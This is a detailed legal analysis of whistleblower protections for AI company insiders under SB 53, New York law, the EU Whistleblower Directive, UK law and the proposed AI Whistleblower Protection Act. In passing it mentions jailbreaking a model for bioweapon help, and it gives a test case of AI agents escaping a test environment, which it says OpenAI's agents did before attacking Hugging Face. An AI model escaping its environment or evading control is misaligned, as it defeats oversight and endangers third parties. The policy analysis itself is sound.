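Many American whistleblower laws don't protect people who report dangers that break no law. An engineer who learns that a developer skipped a required test can report a violation. But if the developer runs every required test, gets an alarming result and releases the model anyway, the engineer has only a danger to report unless some rule forbids the release.

In industries with old and detailed safety rules, a serious danger usually breaks at least one of them. The rules for frontier models are new and seldom define when a model is too dangerous to release. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that, with a little jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), provides extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. California's general whistleblower law would not protect a tester who warned the government about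 this model unless the company had also broken a law. SB 53 now protects some of these warnings, but only those from certain employees about very large dangers.

### Reasonable belief

Most whistleblower laws require an insider to have a reasonable belief, but not to be right. The insider must actually believe the report, and someone else with the same information could sensibly have reached the same conclusion.

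Suppose an engineer searches the company's records for the biological-weapons test, finds nothing, asks two colleagues who have never heard of it, and tells the attorney general that nobody ran it. In fact, a contractor ran the test and kept the results on its own servers. The engineer was wrong but had good reasons, so the protection should still apply. The engineer's position would be much weaker if the contractor's results had been in an unopened email.

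A tester can also reasonably report a danger that turns out not to exist, such as when three chemists tell the tester that a model's weapon instructions would work, but laboratory experiments later show that the instructions fail.

"Good faith" is easier to meet than "reasonable cause to believe", because it requires honesty but not good reasons. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that SB 53 uses both standards. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous reporting channel that large developers must set up. But the ban on retaliation applies only if the employee had "reasonable cause to believe" the report. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, get fired and have no claim under SB 53.

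### The argument for protecting danger reports

The argument begins with a claim few people dispute, that insiders can recognise some serious dangers before legislators have written rules about them. But critics can fairly say that "danger" is a vague standard. People can argue for years about whether a model is dangerous, while whether a company met a 15-day deadline is clear-cut.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not the danger breaks a law. In 2008, a federal appeals court said in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had told The Washington Post that accidents had increased on a busy parkway with too few patrol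 officers. In 2010 the court ruled that her warning met the standard. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe.

Congress has also passed whistleblower laws for particular industries, including nuclear energy in 1978 and later the airlines, according to the CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Some of these laws, such as the one for railways, protect reports of hazardous conditions as well as reports of violations.

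The federal standard won't settle every AI case. Chambers could count officers and accidents, but nobody has comparable statistics for attacks planned with a frontier model, so a judge may have to choose between experts' guesses. Still, a judge could use the court's factors to separate many good reports from weak ones. A researcher who reports that a model due out on Tuesday gave workable weapon instructions in 12 of 20 trials would have a good chance of protection, while one who reports a fear that some future model will escape human control would probably fail.

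Supporters of danger reporting also have to show that officials should hear honest warnings that may turn out to be wrong. A developer could object that protecting such warnings turns ordinary disagreements into lawsuits. Every release involves hundreds of judgements, and someone who was overruled on one, or who expects to be fired for poor work, could call the decision dangerous.

Some employees probably would, but whistleblower protection doesn't let them stop a release. It only bars the company from punishing them for telling someone about it. Limiting protection to violations wouldn't avoid these disputes, because engineers can also disagree about whether a model's security is "adequate" under Article 55.

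Finally, the argument assumes that telling officials about a danger does less harm than keeping it secret. The Institute for Law & AI supports danger reporting, but warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one of the rival's employees. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. These are good reasons to limit who may receive a report, but weaker reasons to forbid a confidential report to a regulator, particularly since a tester can report that a model gives working weapon instructions without including them.

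A harder problem is that the regulator may lack the power to act on a report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The AI Office is better placed, because the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. In the United States, a law protecting employees who report dangers might save their jobs without making anyone safer, unless officials improvise, as the Commerce Department did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic.

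### What each law lets people report

The table gives the belief that an insider needs under each law, leaving aside who the insider is and who receives the report.

| Law | What the insider must reasonably believe |
|---|---|
| California's general law (Labor Code section 1102.5) | The employer has broken a federal, state or local law or rule |
| SB 53 | The developer has broken SB 53, or its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk |
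| New York's general law (Labor Law section 740) | The employer has broken a law or rule, or its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Whistleblower Directive | Someone has broken a listed EU law or defeated its purpose, or is very likely to |
| AWPA (not yet law) | The employer has broken federal law in connection with AI, has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or has a security weakness that could let someone steal a leading model |

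California's general whistleblower law became more useful when SB 53 took effect, because SB 53 gave developers new duties. An employee can now report a developer's false statement about catastrophic risk as a violation, without having to show that the model is dangerous.

Illinois, like New York, protects employees in any industry who report dangers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Illinois protects anyone with a "good faith belief" that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

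The Whistleblower Directive covers acts that defeat the purpose of a law as well as acts that breach it. For example, a developer might tell its safety staff to discuss bad test results only by phone, so that the AI Office will find nothing in the documents it requests. Even if no article of the AI Act forbids this, it defeats the purpose of the Act's documentation duties. But an insider still has to connect the report to an EU law on the Directive's list, so the Directive does not cover a danger that none of those laws deals with.

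### California's catastrophic-risk threshold

SB 53 protects danger reports only when the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

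- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model's contribution was not material.

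Some very large dangers don't fit this list. The Institute for Law & AI imagines a model that gives terrorists excellent guidance on conventional explosives. An attack using that guidance might kill 500 people, but conventional explosives are not on the list of weapons. The institute adds that a cyberattack of any scale doesn't count if a human directs the model to carry it out.

The single-incident rule excludes harm spread across separate incidents. If a model helped 40 poisoners in different cities kill three people each, 120 people would die, but no incident would come close to 50 deaths. LawAI warns that employees might be unable to report such a risk as catastrophic even if it threatened hundreds of lives. This is a strange gap for a law about AI, because one model can have millions of users and make the same mistake with many of them.

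A high threshold benefits developers by keeping minor product complaints out of a law about catastrophes. But employees then have to estimate a death toll before they know whether they can safely speak. LawAI expects this to discourage reporting.

### What AWPA would change

AWPA doesn't require a danger to involve a minimum number of deaths. It also covers dangers to national security, which New York's general law doesn't mention. LawAI considers the protection for danger reports the bill's most important feature.

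The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is especially broad on security. It covers any lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire a state-of-the-art AI system by theft or other means. The security engineer who found 600 accounts with access to a model's weights could report them without showing that the company had broken a promise or that anyone was in danger.

To be protected under the bill when reporting a danger, an employee must report a "failure to appropriately respond" to it, not just the danger itself. In their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) ask Congress to delete these words, which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so courts could take years to work out what it means. Until then, an employer could argue that almost any response,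 such as a meeting or a new line in a policy, was appropriate and that the employee therefore had no protection.

Gitau and colleagues also say that whistleblowers would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response. The burden may be a little lighter, because the bill protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting an AI violation. An employee would need good reasons to think the response was inadequate, not proof. But employees often don't know what managers have done about a problem, which makes even a reasonable belief hard to defend.

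The first person to notice a danger could have the least protection. If a researcher discovers a flaw and tells a manager a few hours later, the company hasn't yet had time to respond badly. Read literally, the bill might protect the researcher's second warning but not the first. A court might avoid that result by finding that the company should have discovered the flaw itself, but the researcher couldn't rely on that.

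The wording looks deliberate. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons (2025) also described the bill as covering failures to respond to dangers. The sponsors may have wanted to give companies a chance to fix problems before the government hears about them, which is reasonable. But the clause applies to internal reports too, which are how a company would normally get that chance.

The bill also leaves out violations of state law. An engineer who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections, unless the breach also violated federal law or involved a danger or security weakness that AWPA covers. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to extend the bill to violations of state AI laws, since the states have moved faster than Congress.

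### Two test cases

In one case, a safety tester has good evidence that a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, and that an attack would kill 49 people. Managers know this and plan to release the model next week without further safeguards.

In the other case, a researcher sees that AI agents could escape a test environment through a flaw in its software, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. The researcher wants to warn the government before the test begins.

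The table assumes that each law covers the person and the recipient, and that AWPA has passed.

| Law | Attack that would kill 49 people | Possible escape from a test |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Not protected, unless the company has also broken a law | Not protected, unless the company has also broken a law |
| SB 53's rule on dangers | Not protected, unless at least two more people would be seriously injured or the damage would exceed $1 billion | Protected only if the escape could foreseeably cause catastrophic harm |
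| New York's general law | Probably protected | Uncertain, because the danger must be to public health or safety |
| Whistleblower Directive | Probably protected, because releasing the model without safeguards would probably breach Article 55 | Uncertain, because the AI Act may not cover unreleased models |
| AWPA | Probably protected, because managers know and have done nothing | Stronger if the company has already ignored a warning |

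The figure of 49 comes from LawAI, which uses it to show how arbitrary California's threshold is. Serious injuries count towards the total, so 49 deaths and two serious injuries would meet the threshold. New York's law covers significant harm to even one person, according to LawAI. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also has no minimum number of deaths, and the Code of Practice lists chemical weapons among the risks developers should assess.

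A risk estimated at 49 deaths may still meet SB 53's threshold if 49 is an average. For example, a 4.9 percent chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people gives an average of 49 deaths. SB 53's threshold depends on how much harm a single incident could cause, so this risk would meet it if a court considered a 4.9 percent chance "material". A tester should therefore report the worst realistic outcome and its probability, because an average could make a catastrophic risk look too small to qualify.

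The researcher's case is harder. Evading a developer's control is on California's list, but the researcher also needs reasonable cause to expect a danger on a catastrophic scale. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that. The researcher could argue that agents able to break into one company might next have reached a hospital or a power grid. Whether that argument is reasonable or speculative would depend on what the agents had done in earlier tests.

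SB 53 doesn't separately protect warnings that a critical safety incident may happen, as LawAI points out. It protects only employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, yet even they can't safely warn of one unless they can also point to a catastrophic risk or a violation.

Under New York's law, the researcher would have to explain how an escape endangers people and not only data. AWPA's mention of national security would help if the agents were good enough at hacking to threaten government systems. Its rule on security weaknesses probably wouldn't help, because a model that gets onto the internet has not necessarily come into anyone else's possession. If the same flaw let outsiders copy the weights, the researcher could report that instead. Sayidali and colleagues discuss a similar case and conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect the employee.

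### Where the federal proposals stand

AWPA has made little visible progress by itself. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, still listed it there in July 2026, with no further activity.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, is less clear about reports of danger. It defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. But it also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers.

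A court could read this reference as giving private AI workers the same right to report dangers, without AWPA's clause about the employer's response. It could also decide that those paragraphs cover only government employees and applicants for government jobs, and so add nothing for an engineer at OpenAI. The sponsors' description fits the narrow reading better, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only reports of "a violation of federal AI law". Congress could remove the doubt by writing the full danger standard into the bill.

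The draft would also turn some dangers into violations. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt, so staff could report a company that hid one. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk also drops California's requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

But for three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically target AI development. Those might include SB 53's whistleblower rules, though general laws such as New York's would stay in force. A safety researcher in California could lose a narrow but explicit right to report dangers and gain an ambiguous one.

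The draft may never get that far. It was meant to collect comments before a formal bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* adds that many observers thought it unlikely to pass the House or even leave committee.

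That leaves the annual defence bill, to which Grassley and Coons offered their version of AWPA as amendment 6115. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens of amendments with slightly lower numbers. The Senate ordered each of them "to lie on the table", meaning senators had filed them but not yet voted on them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. Negotiators worked from the version the committee approved on 16 June and the one the House passed on 22 July. The committee's version predates the amendment, so AI whistleblower protections could have reached the final text only through the House's version or the negotiations.

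On 8 December it was still unconfirmed whether the final text included the AI whistleblower rules. The committee's short announcement doesn't mention them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated the same day, has no section on them in its titles on procurement and research, but they would fit better in a later title or in the division called "Other Matters". Even if the bill includes them, they won't protect anyone until it becomes law.

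## Who may report, and to whom

Whether the law protects a whistleblower depends on who employs them, what their job is and whom they tell. If two people report the same false risk assessment at the same company, the law may protect only one of them.

### Which employers SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies only to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and of the two, only OpenAI had enough revenue to count as a large developer.

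Anthropic has since shown that a company can build leading models with less computing power. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan can see the real figures, while outsiders have to estimate them.

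Kaplan's figure included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. SB 53 counts both, along with the original training run, so Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold if the figure had left them out.

Even so, SB 53 probably covers Anthropic. Kaplan's statement only covers most of the models, and a single model above the threshold makes the company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded the threshold. This is a plausible guess, though Nesov is an outsider.

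The threshold still matters inside a company that SB 53 covers, because the duty to publish a risk report applies only to models above it. If Anthropic published no such report for a smaller Claude model, an engineer would have no breach to report. The protection for warnings about danger is broader, because the Labor Code's definition of catastrophic risk refers to any "foundation model" that a frontier developer builds or uses, whatever its size. A safety tester could therefore warn the attorney general that a smaller Claude model gives expert help with nerve agents.

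SB 53 does not apply to a company that has never crossed the threshold. If a competitor built an equally capable model with 8 × 10^25 operations, it would have no duties under SB 53, and its safety staff would have no special right to report catastrophic dangers. The Labor Code would protect them only through section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which applies to every employer in the state but covers only reports of violations. The same model would be well above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

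An engineer may not know whether the company has used enough computing power for SB 53 to apply. Section 1102.5 protects people who reasonably believe that someone has broken the law, so it might protect an engineer who reasonably but wrongly thought that SB 53 applied. But section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, binds only "a frontier developer". If the employer isn't one, a court might decide that the section doesn't protect the engineer, whatever the engineer believed.

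SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change these definitions. Legislators may get a chance to change them sooner, since Governor Gavin Newsom published proposals for mandatory safety standards and oversight on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

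### Who counts as a covered employee

Section 1107.1 protects a frontier developer's "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how many people that includes. LawAI sets out a broad and a narrow reading and thinks a court may have to choose between them.

On the broad reading, a large share of the company could qualify. Theft of model weights that causes a loss of property is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, and anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for addressing that risk. On the narrow reading, only the safety team qualifies, or even just its members who work on catastrophic risks.

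The definition of "covered employee" can be read broadly or narrowly. "Assessing, managing, or addressing" is a broad phrase, and the act doesn't require risk to be an employee's main responsibility. But the legislature evidently meant to exclude some employees, because section 1107.1 mentions "employees who are not covered employees". A developer could argue that covering almost everybody would make those words pointless. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are likely to be covered.

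The tester who runs a biological-weapons evaluation is a covered employee under both the narrow and the broad reading, but the security engineer who found 600 accounts with access to a model's weights is clearly covered only under the broad reading.

It is harder to say whether a data engineer is covered. Suppose the safety team removed papers about dangerous viruses from the training data, and the engineer notices that someone has put them back. If the company had asked the engineer to keep such papers out, the engineer was managing a risk and has a good claim to be covered. If the job was only to make the data load faster, the engineer has a much weaker claim, even after noticing the same thing.

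Employees can look for evidence of how their company interprets the definition of "covered employee". Section 1107.1, as published on FindLaw, requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either with notices in the workplace or in writing at least once a year. A company that chooses written notices has to decide who gets one, and it would then struggle to argue that someone who received and acknowledged the notice was never covered. Not receiving a notice is much weaker evidence, because the company may have drawn up its list too narrowly.

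LawAI sees one advantage in the limit, since the people responsible for these risks are also the best placed to judge them. But this seems a better reason for giving their reports more weight than for letting a company punish anyone else who reports.

Section 1102.5 protects a person in any job who tells an authority that the company has broken a law, so some critics of SB 53 overstate the gap in protection. SF Public Press reports that several early supporters of the bill regretted the limits in the final version, and that companies could legally have fired many insiders who spoke out in the past, because their jobs were not covered or because they caught a problem before it did any harm. That is a fair description of warnings about dangers that break no law, but it doesn't hold for the reports that section 1102.5 protects.

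### What other employees can do

Section 1107.1 explicitly leaves those general rights in place, including the right of other employees to report breaches of SB 53. A lawyer, recruiter or sales manager who learns that the company published a false risk report can therefore tell the attorney general.

Employees who are not covered cannot safely report a catastrophic danger if the company has complied with every law. Their best option may be to tell a colleague on the safety team. That colleague is a covered employee and can report the danger with protection if the information gives reasonable cause to believe it exists. However, neither section clearly protects the person who passes on the warning. The data engineer, for example, could tell a safety colleague about the virus papers.

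California courts also allow employees to sue when a company fires them for a reason that violates public policy. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) argues that this older rule gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's demanding conditions. The rule could help employees whom section 1107.1 does not cover. But the policy must come from a statute or the constitution, so an employee who warned of an unregulated danger would have to identify a policy that applies.

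### Contractors and outside evaluators

Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects contractors. LawAI considers this a serious gap, because frontier developers often hire contractors to test models and sometimes to manage staff. A contractor who works full-time for one developer over a long period could ask a court to treat the arrangement as employment. The court might agree, but the contractor would find out only after losing the work.

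The exclusion was a choice, because an earlier bill, SB 1047, counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on assessing or managing critical harm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which was stricter and came from the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

An outside evaluation company in California can't punish its own staff for reporting a violation, since section 1102.5 applies to it as well. But retaliation would most likely come from the developer, which can end the contract or refuse access to its next model. LawAI notes that evaluators have no protection against this, whether they report a violation themselves or help with a government investigation.

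This gap will matter more as evaluators get better access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. Their tasks would include verifying safety practices and reporting incidents. If an embedded evaluator and a covered employee found the same false statement in the same logs and both reported it to the attorney general, SB 53 would protect only the employee.

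For now, evaluators' freedom to speak depends mostly on what they negotiate with the companies they examine. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, to say whether its findings depended on them, and to share its main conclusions freely.

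Luskin points out that AWPA, the federal bill, would cover independent contractors and former employees. New York's general whistleblower law already protects former employees, as well as individual contractors who do a company's work and have no employees of their own. A freelance tester in Manhattan therefore has protection that one in San Francisco lacks.

### The Directive's longer list

The Whistleblower Directive usually covers people who learned of a breach through their work. According to Koivula and Koch, this includes employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants, former staff, the self-employed, shareholders, members of management bodies, volunteers and trainees.

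Protection also covers "facilitators", who help someone make a report, and colleagues or relatives who could face retaliation for it. SB 53 has no similar protection for relatives. LawAI thinks this could discourage reports in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. A developer could respond to one spouse's report by passing over the other for promotion.

The most useful provision for outside evaluators is in Article 4 of the Directive, which also protects companies that the insider owns or works for. Under the Directive, cancelling a contract early counts as retaliation. If a Paris-based employee of an evaluation company reported a developer to the AI Office and the developer then cancelled the company's contract, the company itself could have a claim.

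Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive covers people who work on models sold in Europe only if EU law governs their working relationship. They read this as including people based in the EU on a foreign contract and people based elsewhere on an EU contract. Citizenship makes no difference, so an American researcher posted to Dublin is covered, while a French researcher hired in San Francisco normally isn't.

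### Staff in London

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have staff in London, where neither SB 53 nor the Directive normally applies. LawAI reads SB 53 as protecting only people whose employment contract is under California law, and the UK has left the EU. The main British protection is in the Employment Rights Act 1996, which covers workers in every industry.

UK whistleblowing law protects fewer groups of people than the EU Whistleblower Directive. It covers employees, agency workers and some contractors, but generally not job applicants, volunteers or people who run their own business.

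British law allows workers to report a broad range of concerns. A worker can report a danger to any individual's health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths and no need for a breach of law, if the worker reasonably believes that the report is in the public interest. The worker can also report a failure to comply with a legal obligation, including one under foreign law. Someone in London could therefore report a breach of the AI Act or SB 53 even though Britain has no comparable law.

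In the UK, a worker can report to their employer fairly freely. A report to an authority is treated similarly only if the government has officially listed that authority for the subject in question. The list includes regulators for data protection and workplace safety, for example, but the UK has no regulator for frontier models, and the EU's AI Office is a foreign body.

A report to the EU's AI Office would therefore have to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures. The worker must believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain and must behave reasonably in the circumstances. Usually the worker must also have told the employer first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Judges consider the recipient when deciding what was reasonable, so a confidential report to the AI Office should be more likely to count as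 reasonable than a post on social media.

### Reporting inside the company

All of these laws protect at least some reports to managers. California also protects an employee who reports a violation to any colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. But when a covered employee reports a catastrophic danger to a colleague, the report is protected only if that colleague is a manager or another covered employee with that authority.

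Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must send the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. They must share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses. Smaller frontier developers don't have to set up such a process.

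SB 53 requires monthly updates to the person who made the report, so an anonymous channel must work in both directions, for example through an online inbox opened with a code. Otherwise, the act requires only that the process be "reasonable". LawAI worries that a company could put its own lawyers in charge, whose duty is to the company and not to the insider. The act also doesn't stop a company from trying to identify who made a report, which is easier when fewer people can use the channel. If only 12 people count as covered employees and a report describes a meeting that three of them attended, the insider has very little anonymity.

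Opening the channel to all staff would make it safer for everyone who uses it. LawAI believes that other employees are already protected if they use it to report violations, because the people who run it necessarily have authority to investigate. But the act doesn't require companies to give those employees access.

In the EU, companies with 50 or more employees must have an internal channel with an impartial person or department to handle reports. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Insiders can report to an authority without using the internal channel first, or use both at once, according to Koivula and Koch. In New York, insiders who report to an authority are usually protected only if they first tried to tell their employer, with exceptions for cases such as an imminent and serious danger.

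### American authorities

For a covered employee in California, the attorney general is the safest outside recipient, because section 1107.1 names the office as a recipient for reports of both violations and catastrophic dangers. Employees can call the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. Staff there refer calls to whichever authority should review them.

Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This probably matters little, since the section also protects reports to "a federal authority", which would include the US attorney general.

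The Office of Emergency Services is a riskier choice, although its public incident form makes it a natural place to report a dangerous model. It can receive reports of legal violations under section 1102.5 because it is a government agency. But section 1107.1 doesn't list it as a recipient for reports of dangers that break no law, so a covered employee who sent such a report there instead of to the attorney general could lose protection.

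SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority". The phrase should include testers at CAISI, the federal body that evaluates models, but LawAI and Luskin doubt that it includes members of Congress. Other laws, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud, explicitly name members of Congress. An employee who wanted to brief a senator could first make a protected report to the attorney general, though that wouldn't clearly protect the briefing.

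LawAI criticises SB 53 for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality when employees contact the state. Two other rules offer limited protection. The law behind the hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential, but only during their initial review. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from public records requests, including those from journalists or the company, according to the California Legislature. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of these reports with anonymised totals.

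### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its own channel for insiders on 24 November 2025. The European Commission says people can use it if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They don't have to live in the EU.

An insider can write a report in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous throughout. The tool creates a secure inbox where officials can ask further questions and the insider can answer them and follow the case. Being able to ask questions matters a great deal with technical evidence. For example, officials who receive a list of job records from a test cluster will almost certainly need to ask what the columns mean.

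The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) supports insiders at AI companies. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes the commitments behind the channel.

- Three dedicated members of staff receive all reports.
- The AI Office confirms receipt within seven days.
- It gives feedback on the outcome within three months, or six in some cases.
- It needs the insider's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties.

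AIWI points out that the AI Office accepted these confidentiality standards voluntarily, since the Directive imposes them on national authorities, not EU bodies. AIWI had some input into the channel's policies, so its assessment isn't fully independent. It also says it can't verify how well the protections work in practice.

Those deadlines suit reports about a false training-data summary better than reports about a dangerous release, because a tester who expects a model to come out next week can't wait three months. The AI Office is free to act sooner, but the insider should put the release date in the first line of the report.

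The tool also accepts reports that fall outside the law's protection. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information on activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", which someone might reasonably take as an invitation to report dangers that break no rule. The AI Office will read such a report, but the Directive protects people only when they report breaches of the laws it covers.

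If a company identifies an anonymous insider and retaliates, the Directive gives the insider the same rights as someone who signed the report. The Directive also treats a report to an EU body like one to a national authority. Koivula and Koch nonetheless expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could then pass the case to Brussels. They wrote before the AI Act rules took effect and before it was clear how the channels would fit together.

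### Whether national laws cover the AI Act yet

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the Directive to reports of AI Act breaches. But a fired employee normally goes to a national court and relies on national law. Every member state had passed a law implementing the Directive by July 2025, though the Commission found in 2024 that several of these laws fell short of it, including on which breaches they covered.

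There appears to be no public count of how many states have since updated their laws for the AI Act. Such updates matter more in some countries than in others. Ireland's law covers a failure to comply with almost any legal obligation, and France's covers any breach of EU law, so neither needed a special amendment. Germany's law covers a list of subjects, so an engineer in Berlin may want a lawyer to check whether the list includes the AI Act before making a report.

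If a national whistleblower law doesn't cover breaches of the AI Act, an insider could still argue that Article 87 of the Act makes the Directive's protections apply. A directive by itself usually creates duties for governments, not private employers, but the AI Act is a regulation, and regulations can bind companies directly. The company would answer that a one-sentence reference to the Directive can't turn instructions to governments into duties for employers. No court appears to have settled the point.

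The other argument, from AIWI, is that the AI Act is a product safety law. National laws already had to protect reports about product safety, so they might cover reports of breaches of the Act without amendment. This is more plausible for AI built into a toy or a lift than for a general-purpose model, which the Act regulates under separate rules.

National authorities may not be ready to receive reports about AI. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not yet designated a body to receive them, even though many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. This is less of a problem for reports about frontier developers, which can go through the AI Office's own tool.

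### Going public

SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect people who go to the press or post online, even when the danger is imminent. The Directive protects them in some cases, mainly when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent.

An authority usually has three months to respond, or six in exceptional cases, and a reply alone does not prevent disclosure. If the AI Office replied after ten weeks that it had noted the concern and then did nothing, the insider could argue that the office had failed to act.

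Imminent danger includes the risk of physical harm or irreversible damage. An insider can also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the authority is colluding with the company or that reporting to it would lead to retaliation.

The argument for irreversible damage is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because no regulator can get them back once thousands of people have downloaded them. A developer that offers the same model only through its own website can switch it off, so an insider would find it harder to explain why the AI Office couldn't deal with the problem after release. Koivula and Koch write that member states have implemented this part of the Directive differently and often treat public disclosure as a last resort.

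### Who has protection, and where

The table applies when the insider has good grounds for the report and the relevant law covers its content. For people in the EU, national law must also cover AI Act breaches.

| Insider | Manager or company channel | Domestic authority | AI Office | Press or public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee in California | Yes, for violations and catastrophic dangers | Yes for both, if the attorney general or a federal authority receives the report | Uncertain for violations, no for dangers | No |
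| Other employee in California | Yes, for violations | Yes, for violations | Uncertain | No |
| Contractor or outside evaluator in California | No | No | No | No |
| Employee or individual contractor in New York | Yes | Yes, usually after telling the employer | No | No |
| Person whose work relationship EU law governs | Yes | Yes | Yes | In limited cases |
| Worker in London | Yes | Yes, if the authority is on the official list for the subject | Under stricter conditions | Under stricter conditions |

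### A California employee who reports to Brussels

Suppose an evaluation engineer in San Francisco learns that nobody ran the biological-weapons test for a model now on sale in Europe. The engineer knows that the AI Office can demand the results file, and sends it the job records through its reporting tool.

The AI Office accepts the report and confirms receipt within a week. It then asks the developer for all its test results from that quarter. The request doesn't mention the missing test, but managers start asking who could have known about it, and a month later the company fires the engineer.

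The Directive doesn't protect the engineer, who works in California on a California contract. AIWI says a California employee can use the channel but won't get EU protection against retaliation. The AI Office can still fine the developer for breaking the AI Act, but it can't give the engineer the job back.

California law may not help much either. Section 1107.1 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority and certain people inside the company, and the AI Office is none of these. Section 1102.5 protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" and doesn't specify that the agency must be American. But the report has to reveal a breach of federal, state or local law, so a breach of the AI Act doesn't count. The engineer's best argument is that the developer had promised the test in its framework, so the same conduct also broke SB 53. A court could accept that, or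 it could decide that California's legislature never had foreign regulators in mind. If the engineer instead reported a false entry in an EU training-data summary, there might be no breach of American law to cite.

The engineer would have been in a better position if they had first sent the same records to California's attorney general, because that report would clearly qualify for protection. The company could still say that it had objected only to the report to Brussels, and the engineer would then have to show that the California report contributed to the dismissal.

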